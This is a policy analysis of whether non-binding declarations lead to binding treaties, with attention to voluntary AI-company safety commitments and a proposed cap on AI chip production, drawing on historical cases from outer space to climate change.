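The companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training if its safety measures were inadequate. A chip cap could have a similar problem if each government could revise its own ceiling.

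A precise pledge at least gives critics something to cite. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later. That August, 60 members of the British Parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them, and the politicians had no means of penalizing it.

### The 2023 White House commitments

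The most detailed study of whether companies keep such promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies that President Joe Biden's administration announced in July 2023. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous abilities. They searched material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed 75.6 percent of the time. The whole team settled the remaining cases.

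The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, while Apple, the last company to sign, scored 13. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this area as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but its individual scores imply the lower figure. Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34 percent), and only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government.

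The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protected its model weights well but kept the details secret, which is sometimes sensible for security, would score zero. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated images and sound, but many met those indicators automatically because they made no such models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it.

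Here too, companies may have done what they pledged because they already planned to. Every company met the indicator on reporting what its models can do, which also advertises the models. The seven companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better, which would be an example of screening. The study cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report after six months on what they had done for each commitment and whether they had changed anything because of it.

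Since the study's cutoff, legislators have turned some of these promises into legal duties. The California law that defines catastrophic risk, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The EU's AI Act imposes related duties on developers of the most powerful models. A company's 2024 score is therefore a poor guide to what it discloses now, and any improvement since then may be due more to the law than to its earlier promise.

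### The White House accord of September 2026

A newer agreement offers a chance to watch whether a voluntary text becomes costlier to ignore after companies sign it. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

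- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into computer systems;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The tech companies' accord to "self-police" AI development created no legal duties, though the signers wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI development, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so the companies had little reason to fear punishment from him. NPR also reported that the companies were already taking some of the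 steps in some form or had previously promised to take them.

The government then began to add pressure. Its new AI task force held its first official meeting in October and warned companies that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which the accord had lacked. The table follows the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) and adds what an outsider could check.

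| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Only if the company describes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only if the company publishes them |
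| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Only if the company reports it |

None of these dates had arrived by early December. The commitments are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies could also hire their auditors on time but give them little to examine. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is fair.

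Defenders see the accord as a reasonable beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways and a path toward self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions open. The White House task force may let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body could discourage breaches if it could discipline or expel members, or it could protect members from stricter rules.

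Some evidence suggests that lawyers expect voluntary promises to have consequences. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the law firm WilmerHale advised clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more congressional oversight, to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments", and to make sure their commitments matched what they told Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that promised an outside audit and never arranged one could face questions at a hearing, or a lawsuit claiming that it had misled customers. An auditor's report would make a hearing or lawsuit riskier for a company, because it could show what the company knew.

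If the consequences of breaking their pledges grow, companies that never intended to follow through may regret signing. Their conduct in 2027 would then be worth watching, although their signatures would be no more informative, since they signed before the deadlines existed. A company that let an auditor examine its most capable models and published the results would be taking a real risk.

Governments could add deadlines and outside reviewers to a summit declaration in the same way. But Congress can summon Meta's executives and California can fine the company, while no authority has comparable power over South Korea or the Netherlands. If a reviewer found that either country had broken a pledge, other governments would still have to decide whether punishing it was worth the harm to themselves.

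## Non-binding declarations that came before binding treaties

Governments have sometimes turned non-binding texts into binding law, as they did for outer space, human rights, pollution of the North Sea and trade in hazardous chemicals. Because a binding text followed in all four cases, they don't show how often this happens, but they help to explain what the earlier text contributed. The table covers the same five questions for each case.

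| | Outer space | Human rights | North Sea | Hazardous chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding text | UN declaration, December 1963 | Universal Declaration, December 1948 | London declaration, November 1987 | Voluntary consent procedure, 1989 |
| Binding text | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | Two covenants, December 1966 | EU directives, 1991; convention, September 1992 | Rotterdam Convention, September 1998 |
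| How many years passed? | 3 | 18 | About 4 to 5 | 9 |
| What did the binding text cost the states that mattered most? | Little | A lot if they kept it, little if they ignored it | Heavy spending on sewage treatment, and limits on farms | Paperwork and some lost exports |
| Had those states endorsed the earlier text? | Yes | The United States had; the Soviet Union abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Was conduct monitored in between? | Only by each superpower's own means | Hardly | Yes, through progress reports | Partly |
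| What moved the talks? | The approach of Moon landings | Decolonization | Public alarm over dying fish and seals | Importing countries' demand for information |

### Outer space

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding texts on space in late 1963. One of them, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), a resolution of 17 October, welcomed American and Soviet statements that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space, and called on all states to refrain from doing so. The superpowers had got this far only because the United States gave up its demand for inspections. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, quickly proposed a joint declaration after Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, made clear to a Soviet counterpart that the United States would not insist on them.

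On 13 December 1963, the UN General Assembly adopted the broader *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* without a vote. Under the declaration, all states were free to explore space, none could claim territory there, and each was liable for damage its spacecraft caused. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty containing these principles just over three years later, on 27 January 1967. The Bletchley declaration is now almost as old as the 1963 declaration was when that treaty was signed.

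The race to the Moon made a treaty urgent. In February 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing there. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, reports that American officials feared astronauts would land before governments had agreed not to claim territory. In May, President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty, saying the time was "ripe for action" (*Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty*, 1966). Both superpowers submitted drafts on 16 June. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the UN space committee had agreed on a text by 8 December, seven months after Johnson's call.

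The superpowers gave up little by joining the Outer Space Treaty. It bans nuclear weapons from orbit and military bases from the Moon, but American officials already thought that bombs in orbit would be less practical than missiles launched from the ground or submarines. Spy satellites remained legal. General Earle Wheeler, the highest-ranking American officer, told senators that military work in space would probably double, partly to check on the Soviet Union. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0.

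Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead through part of an orbit. The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, later said that such tests did not violate the treaty, because the missile carried no warhead and did not complete an orbit. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* argues that the administration read the treaty this leniently largely because it needed Soviet help to finish a more important one, on the spread of nuclear weapons.

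Between 1963 and 1967 the United States had no duty to verify the Soviet pledge, and the Soviet Union had agreed to it on condition that nobody would inspect its payloads before launch. Verification became a greater concern as the pledge was about to become binding. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, warned that they could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. The administration went ahead because a single hidden bomb would not upset the strategic balance and a large program would be difficult to conceal. The parties to a chip cap could reason the same way about secret factories, which would be hard to hide at any useful scale. They would find it harder to detect that a known factory was making more chips than it reported.

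### Human rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights took much longer to lead to binding law, although governments had planned a treaty from the start. On 10 December 1948, 48 states voted for the declaration, eight abstained and none voted against. The same day, the General Assembly asked its human rights commission to continue work on a covenant. It adopted two on 16 December 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. They entered into force in 1976, once 35 states had ratified each.

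The United States voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but in 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Senate that the country would not join a human rights covenant. Some senators feared that such a treaty would let international bodies challenge racial segregation, and wanted to amend the Constitution to restrict the use of treaties. The United States ratified the covenant on civil and political rights only in 1992, with reservations that left American law almost unchanged, and has never ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.

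The Soviet Union abstained from the 1948 vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and in 1973 it ratified the two binding covenants that followed. The covenants required it to allow free speech and emigration, but it continued to imprison dissidents. It did not let its citizens complain to the UN committee that monitors civil and political rights until 1991, a few months before the country broke up. A government that did not intend to comply therefore gave up little by ratifying.

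The UN did little to monitor governments' conduct before the covenants. Its human rights commission decided in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints. From 1956 the UN asked governments for a report every three years, but it could not make them send one or correct what they reported.

Decolonization did much to change the negotiations that led from the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to the two binding covenants of 1966. UN membership grew from 58 to 122 over that period, and many of the new members wanted binding rules against racial discrimination. They also wanted a right of peoples to govern themselves, which is not in the declaration but is the first article of both covenants.

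### The North Sea

Ministers from eight countries met in Bremen in 1984 to discuss pollution of the North Sea. At their second conference, in London in November 1987, they promised cuts "of the order of 50%" between 1985 and 1995 in the hazardous substances that rivers carried into the sea and in the nutrients reaching sensitive areas. The nutrients, nitrogen and phosphorus, come mainly from farms and sewage and feed algae, which use up the water's oxygen when they decay. The ministers also agreed to stop dumping harmful industrial waste and, later, burning waste at sea. In 1990 they set a target of cutting mercury, lead, cadmium and dioxins by 70%.

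Binding law followed quickly. In 1991 what is now the European Union adopted two directives, which its member states must carry out. One requires towns to treat their sewage. The other limits the manure farmers may spread in areas vulnerable to nitrate pollution, normally to an amount containing 170 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year. In September 1992 governments around the northeast Atlantic adopted the OSPAR Convention, which replaced two older treaties, one on dumping and one on pollution from land.

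Environmental disasters at sea had increased the pressure on governments. In the spring of 1988, six months after the London conference, toxic algae killed fish along the coasts of Norway and Sweden. That year a virus also killed about 18,000 seals in the region, and many people blamed pollution.

The sewage directive required tens of billions of euros in new treatment works across the EU. Britain had long relied on the sea to dilute its sewage, and it continued to resist stricter rules after endorsing the 1987 declaration. Shortly before the 1990 conference, the government announced that it would stop dumping sewage sludge at sea by the end of 1998 and treat far more of the sewage it discharged there. The next year it accepted the directive, which it could have vetoed.

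The North Sea governments had also agreed to monitor their progress, and they drew up national plans, measured what entered the sea and reported the results to later conferences. By 1995 most had roughly met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen. Much of the phosphorus came from sewage, so water companies could spread the cost of removing it over millions of customers. The largest source of nitrogen was farming, and each farmer had much more to lose than each water customer. Norway, for instance, agreed in 1989 on a 50 percent tax on commercial fertilizer, but cut it to a third of that in the final negotiations between its environmental and agricultural authorities.

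Farmers' resistance remained a problem after the rules became binding. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Netherlands had not properly implemented the nitrates directive, although it had endorsed the North Sea declarations and accepted the directive. The country later obtained permission for some farms to exceed the normal manure limit. A chip cap could face the same problem, since a government can sincerely sign a declaration of restraint, accept a binding version and still protect an important industry from its full effect.

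### Hazardous chemicals

In the 1980s many developing countries imported pesticides that richer countries had banned or severely restricted at home, often without being told the reasons for those restrictions. In 1989 two UN bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme, introduced a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent. When a government banned a chemical to protect health or the environment, the two bodies could add it to a list and send other governments information about its risks. Each importing country then decided whether to accept the chemical, and exporting countries were supposed to make their firms respect that decision.

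The Rotterdam Convention of 10 September 1998 made this procedure binding for its parties. Governments had discussed this at the Rio environmental summit in 1992, and negotiated the text between March 1996 and March 1998. Importing countries wanted assurance that exporters would respect their decisions. Large chemical companies also found the rules acceptable, as the rules threatened them less than outright export bans would have.

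About 150 countries, including the main exporters, took part in the voluntary procedure. They named officials to handle the decisions, and the two UN bodies circulated the results, so exporters and other governments could see which countries had refused a chemical. But no authority could punish a company for shipping a chemical to a country that had refused it.

The convention entered into force in 2004. When a rich country ratified it, that country's exports of the listed chemicals to developing countries seem to have fallen by about 7 percent. The convention now has 165 parties, according to Boston University's *The Effectiveness of Global Chemicals Treaties*, which adds that pesticides and other chemicals continue to do much harm. The United States, a major exporter, signed the convention in 1998 but has never ratified it.

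The binding version is weaker than the voluntary one in one respect, because adding a chemical to its list is harder. A ban in a single country was enough to make a chemical eligible for the voluntary list. Under the convention, two countries in different regions must normally have banned or severely restricted it, and all the parties must then agree to list it. Countries that mine or use chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, have repeatedly blocked its listing, although listing would not ban the trade. This fits Raustiala's argument that governments often accept legal force only in return for weaker obligations. A chip treaty that let every party veto changes to the definition of an AI chip would probably have the same problem.

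### Which of these texts limited an industry

Only the North Sea case involved strict limits on established industries, and even there governments mostly restricted pollution rather than production. The manure rule comes closest to a production cap, because a farmer who cannot dispose of more manure may be unable to keep more animals. But the farmer can pay to transport the manure elsewhere, and a chipmaker under a production cap would have no equivalent option.

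Like the Dutch and Japanese export controls, the Rotterdam Convention restricts some sales but does not limit how much a company may produce. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorize and supervise private activities in space, but there was hardly any private space industry when it was signed in 1967. The human rights covenants cover matters such as fair wages and safe working conditions, which can raise employers' costs without limiting their output.

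The Montreal Protocol did limit production, but governments negotiated it under a binding 1985 framework convention. None of the four cases is therefore a precedent for moving from a non-binding declaration to a cap on a profitable industry's production.

### Settling the wording

A declaration can make a treaty easier to negotiate by settling the wording in advance. The best example is the Outer Space Treaty. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) traces the treaty's articles to earlier texts. At least six of the 17 articles draw heavily on the December 1963 declaration, and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit repeats the October resolution. Negotiators discussed the article against claiming territory for only a few minutes. Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the two superpowers already agreed on 80 percent of the treaty when the talks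 began.

The negotiators spent most of their time on questions the 1963 declaration had not settled. The United States wanted access to installations on the Moon "at all times", while the Soviet Union would allow visits only on a reciprocal basis. The Soviet Union also wanted any country that let one party track satellites from its territory to give all parties the same right. In the fall of 1966 the Soviet Union dropped its demand on tracking stations, and the United States accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice.

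Some of the agreed wording also caused difficulty when states began turning it into binding law. The declaration had made international organizations responsible for following its principles in space. Dembling and Arons explain that putting this in a treaty raised new questions, including whether an organization could become a party and whether the treaty's rules would bind the organization's members that had not joined the treaty. Developing countries insisted on moving a phrase about benefits for all countries from the preamble of the Soviet draft into the first article, where it would have legal force.

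Having wording ready is especially useful after a disaster. Boyle (1999), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship of Treaties and Soft Law*, notes that guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency formed the basis of a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents. The agency had issued the guidelines in 1985, and after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted the treaty in only five months. A detailed declaration on reporting AI accidents could serve the same purpose, though a duty to report accidents is much less of a burden than a limit on production.

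Although the 1948 human rights declaration provided good wording, negotiators still needed 18 years to agree on the covenants, partly because they disagreed about whether and how to monitor compliance. The covenants contain most of the rights in the declaration but leave out the right to own property, on which governments could not agree. The Rotterdam talks went faster. Shelton (2008), in *Soft Law*, cites them as a recent case in which work on a non-binding text had made it easier to reach consensus on a binding one. The North Sea declarations supplied goals more than wording, since the EU directives prescribe sewage treatment and farming rules and do not repeat the 50 percent target.

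A declaration's wording helps treaty negotiators when the treaty is meant to say much the same thing. The AI summit texts would save little time in negotiating a cap on chip production, because they contain nothing on production limits. They could help more with a treaty on testing AI models.

### Identifying willing states

The declarations were much less useful for predicting which governments would accept binding rules. Six of the eight states that abstained from the 1948 human rights vote (the Soviet Union, Belarus, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia) had ratified both covenants by the end of 1977, compared with fewer than half of the 48 supporters. Treating a vote in favor as a sign of willingness to ratify would therefore have been misleading. The six were communist governments that ratified without accepting much change at home, so an observer who cared about compliance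 would have judged them differently, but would have needed more evidence than the vote.

The 1963 declaration on outer space was adopted without a vote, so there is no dissent to learn from. Shelton points out that many more states helped to draft and adopt it than were active in space, which she considers more democratic than leaving the rules to the two superpowers. But most of these states gave up nothing by agreeing not to put bombs in orbit. Most signatories to the New Delhi declaration also gave up nothing, because they have no advanced chip industry to restrain.

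The negotiations before the October 1963 resolution were more informative than its adoption. When the United States stopped asking for inspections, the Soviet Union quickly proposed a ban. This suggested that the Soviets would accept a limit on weapons in orbit but not foreign inspectors at their launch sites, and their position in 1966 was consistent with that. Observers of AI summits could similarly learn more from the drafts than from the lists of signatories, especially if they knew which governments asked for a sentence to be weakened and which agreed once it was removed.

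Britain endorsed the London declaration in 1987, but so did more willing countries such as Denmark, so endorsement did not show how committed Britain was. Its decisions on sludge and sewage three years later were better evidence of commitment because they required spending. The United States took part in the voluntary procedure on chemicals and signed the convention that followed, but has not ratified it.

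### Creating a process with reviews

A declaration can also start a series of meetings at which governments have to account for what they have done, as happened with the North Sea conferences. A minister who endorsed a 50 percent reduction in 1987 knew that colleagues would compare the countries' figures a few years later. The target was only "of the order of" 50 percent, but it had a baseline year and a deadline, so journalists and environmental groups could work out which countries were behind. Norway dropped the words "of the order of" when it adopted the reduction as a national goal.

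The voluntary chemicals procedure gave governments officials, forms and several years of experience before the rules became binding. Negotiators could therefore debate changes to a working system instead of inventing one. They also kept a voluntary version of it running until the convention entered into force.

The UN held regular meetings on space but did not review what states did. The legal subcommittee of its space committee had held four sessions by the end of 1965, mostly on astronauts and liability, so Johnson had a place to send his proposal. Two days after he made it, Ambassador Goldberg asked for a meeting. He submitted the American draft the following month, explaining in the letter attached to *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966) that progress in space was too fast to allow delay. For human rights, the UN had a commission and asked for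 reports, but neither put much pressure on governments.

Of the three mechanisms, regular reviews seem most likely to have helped bring about costly limits, though the evidence comes mainly from the North Sea. Their effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the fish and seal deaths and the EU's power to make law. Regular reviews can also end, as the North Sea ministers' meetings did in 2006 with the one that issued the *Gothenburg Declaration* on shipping and fisheries.

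The AI summits meet regularly, but none has published a comparison of what each government did about its earlier promises, even after the Seoul ministers' deadline for risk thresholds passed. The scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley does not grade countries on their conduct, whereas the North Sea progress reports let readers do so themselves.

### How soft and hard law worked together

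Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared non-binding and binding institutions in three areas: the North Sea, cross-border air pollution, and fisheries subsidies. They confirmed that governments adopt ambitious goals more easily in non-binding bodies. They found that flexibility about which countries take part and which sectors they emphasize mattered more than the usual explanations, which are that ministers can avoid a vote in parliament and worry less about the cost of complying.

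At the North Sea conferences, eight coastal countries could set a target for their own sea without first persuading Greece or Portugal, as they would have had to do in the EU. For AI chips, the equivalent would be a declaration by the few governments whose firms make the chips, chipmaking machines and memory. The AI summits have instead moved toward larger groups, and a text as widely endorsed as the New Delhi declaration has to suit many governments with other priorities.

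The study also found that ambitious non-binding bodies put pressure on reluctant states during negotiations over binding rules. Britain's change of position in 1990 is consistent with this. But the pressure depended partly on whether the issue was politically prominent and whether governments broadly agreed on the risks and how to deal with them. AI is prominent enough, but governments agree far less on how dangerous it is, and hardly at all on whether limiting chips would be a good response.

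Binding law did more to change behavior afterward. Skjærseth and colleagues attribute this to more thorough negotiation and preparation, provided that governments did not water down the targets in the process. When officials expect a court to hold their country to a text, they have more reason to work out in advance which ministry will act, who will pay and what domestic laws must change. The EU's ability to enforce its directives is another likely reason, based on the comparison of air pollution rules in *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions*. A chip treaty would have no institution like the EU to enforce it unless its parties created one.

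But strict checks are possible without a treaty. Skjærseth and colleagues concluded that non-binding institutions can also set up intrusive verification and review procedures, which account for part of hard law's advantage. Governments of chipmaking countries could therefore start by agreeing to report their factories' output every year and let experts from the other countries examine the figures. No firm would have to produce less, but each government would accept some of the inspection that a cap would need.

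A review has limited effect when there is a strong conflict of interest. *Soft law, solid implementation* studied how Norway carried out non-binding recommendations from the Arctic Council, a forum of governments with Arctic territory. Precise wording, monitoring and the involvement of affected groups all had some influence on the results, but the most important condition was the absence of "malignancy", the study's term for a serious conflict among the interests involved. A production cap on AI chips would provoke a great deal of this kind of conflict.

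## Declarations that no treaty followed, and how often treaties follow

Governments have also adopted declarations on forests, human cloning and autonomous weapons, but no treaty has followed any of them. Climate change is a mixed case, because the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 came before the Paris Agreement of 2015, a binding treaty whose national targets are not binding. The table covers the same five questions for these cases as for outer space, human rights, the North Sea and hazardous chemicals.

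| | Forests | Human cloning | Autonomous weapons | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding text | Forest Principles, June 1992 | UN declaration, March 2005 | Guiding principles, November 2019 | Copenhagen Accord, December 2009 |
| Binding text | None | None | None so far | Paris Agreement, December 2015, with non-binding national targets |
| How many years passed? | 34 so far | 21 so far | 7 so far | 6 |
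| What would binding limits cost the states that mattered most? | Income from timber and farmland | Medical research, if the ban covered it | Weapons their armed forces want | Large cuts in fossil fuel use |
| Had those states endorsed the earlier text? | Yes | They were divided | Yes | Yes |
| Was conduct monitored? | Yes, increasingly by satellite | No | Hardly | Yes, through national reports |
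| What stalled or moved the talks? | Disputes over sovereignty and money | A dispute over research on embryos | American and Russian opposition | Letting each country set its own target |

### Forests

In 1990 the leaders of the G7 called for a forest treaty and hoped to have it ready by 1992. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected that forests belonged to the countries where they grew, and that rich countries had already cleared many of their own. At the Rio environmental summit in June 1992, governments settled for the Forest Principles, which recognize each state's right to exploit its own forests.

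By 1997 Malaysia favored a treaty, while the United States, which had wanted one at Rio, opposed it. Neither government's statements in 1992 had predicted its position five years later. UN bodies continued to discuss forests, but in 2007 the General Assembly adopted only another non-binding text.

Governments have also missed more specific promises. In 2014 about 40 governments endorsed the New York Declaration on Forests, which aimed to halve the loss of natural forests by 2020 and end it by 2030, but the loss did not halve by 2020. At Glasgow in November 2021, the leaders of more than 140 countries promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. Recent estimates still put deforestation at about 8 to 11 million hectares a year, and the lower figure is nearly the area of Austria.

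Indonesia endorsed the Glasgow pledge, but within days its environment minister said it would be unfair to make the country end deforestation by 2030. Brazil had declined to endorse the New York declaration, but this was not a sign that it would do nothing, since its own policies had helped cut clearing in the Amazon by more than three quarters between 2004 and 2012.

Like a chip cap, a forest treaty would have global benefits but put much of the cost on a few countries, such as Brazil and Indonesia, that have much of the world's tropical forest. The Glasgow leaders set a worldwide goal without dividing it into national shares, so each government could blame the others for missing it. A declaration that capped global chip output without setting national shares would have the same weakness.

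### Human cloning

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban reproductive cloning, the creation of cloned babies. Hardly any government wanted to allow that, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, Belgium and others wanted to permit. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter.

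After giving up on a treaty, the General Assembly adopted a declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments that permitted research could argue that it was compatible with both.

This divided vote was a poor guide to which governments would ban cloned babies, though it might seem more informative than the near-unanimous support for the New Delhi declaration. The votes reflected governments' views on embryo research. Britain, Japan and South Korea voted against the text although all three had already outlawed reproductive cloning. The United States voted for it, but Congress has never passed a federal ban on either kind of cloning.

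Some governments insisted on a broad treaty, so the negotiators failed to get a narrower one that nearly everyone could have accepted. Supporters of a cap on chip production could cause a similar deadlock if they rejected any treaty on testing AI models that left out the cap.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2019 the parties, including the United States and Russia, endorsed 11 guiding principles. The principles affirm, for instance, that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they do not require any government to give up a weapon.

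Seven years later the parties had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, reported during the conference that 98 states supported binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), this count includes states that were only open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Le Poidevin (2026) had already reported their opposition in September, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

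*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the delegates weakened the proposal over the last two days.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
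| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Overnight | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without mention of prohibitions |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules, but other reports agree on the result. An expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots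 agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty.

Russia's resistance to the word "negotiate" was much more informative than its endorsement of the 2019 principles. The parties decide by consensus, so Russia could have joined the negotiations and still blocked any treaty. Its refusal even to negotiate suggests that it was very unwilling to accept new rules, or at least wanted to avoid the pressure of negotiations. The support of the 98 states is weaker evidence, because many of them have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up.

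The supporters could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the reluctant powers. Other governments did this to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A landmine ban removes its members' mines even if other countries stay out, but a cap on chip production would not cover most of that production unless Taiwan joined.

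### From Copenhagen to Paris

Climate negotiators began with binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set legal limits on most developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. At Copenhagen in December 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor. A smaller group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, wrote the non-binding Copenhagen Accord, under which countries would list their own emission targets. An earlier draft had set a deadline for a binding treaty, but the leaders removed the deadline. Several countries, including Bolivia and Venezuela, objected to the accord, so the conference only "took note" of it.

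Under this approach, known as pledge and review, each country chooses its target and others examine its progress. Negotiators forcefully rejected the idea after Copenhagen (Milkoreit, *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*), but it became the basis of the Paris Agreement six years later. *Paris* (Keohane and Oppenheimer, 2016) describes the agreement as a decisive break from Kyoto's system of targets and timetables.

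The Paris Agreement is a treaty that creates legal obligations, as Bodansky (2016) argued against scholars who had called it voluntary or a statement of good intentions. Each party must prepare a national target, communicate it and take domestic measures aimed at achieving it. But a party that takes such measures and still misses its target has not broken the treaty.

The European Union, small island states and many African countries had wanted binding targets. Lawrence and Wong (2017), in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, attribute the compromise largely to the United States, which needed an agreement that the president could join without Senate approval. On the last day, American officials found that the final text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with emission targets, instead of the "should" they had expected. The French hosts treated the word as a typing error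 and changed it to "should".

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Lawrence and Wong think that binding targets might have made withdrawal harder, but that the United States would very probably not have joined a treaty with binding targets.

The Copenhagen Accord was a good guide to the kind of treaty governments would accept. The treaty they later adopted made the procedure binding but let each government set its own target, much as the Accord had in 2009. If a treaty grew out of the AI summits in the same way, governments might have to publish a national ceiling on chip output but could set it wherever they liked. A ceiling above what a country's factories would produce anyway would not limit production.

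### Why successful cases can mislead

Looking back from treaties to the declarations that came before them gives an exaggerated idea of how often declarations succeed. Suppose that 80 of 100 treaties had a non-binding precursor. It would be tempting to conclude that a declaration usually leads to a treaty. But if those 80 precursors came from a total of 1,000 declarations, the chance that a declaration led to a treaty was:

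80 ÷ 1,000 = 8 percent

The other 920 declarations are easy to overlook because historians of a treaty look for its origins, and few people write about declarations that didn't lead to a treaty.

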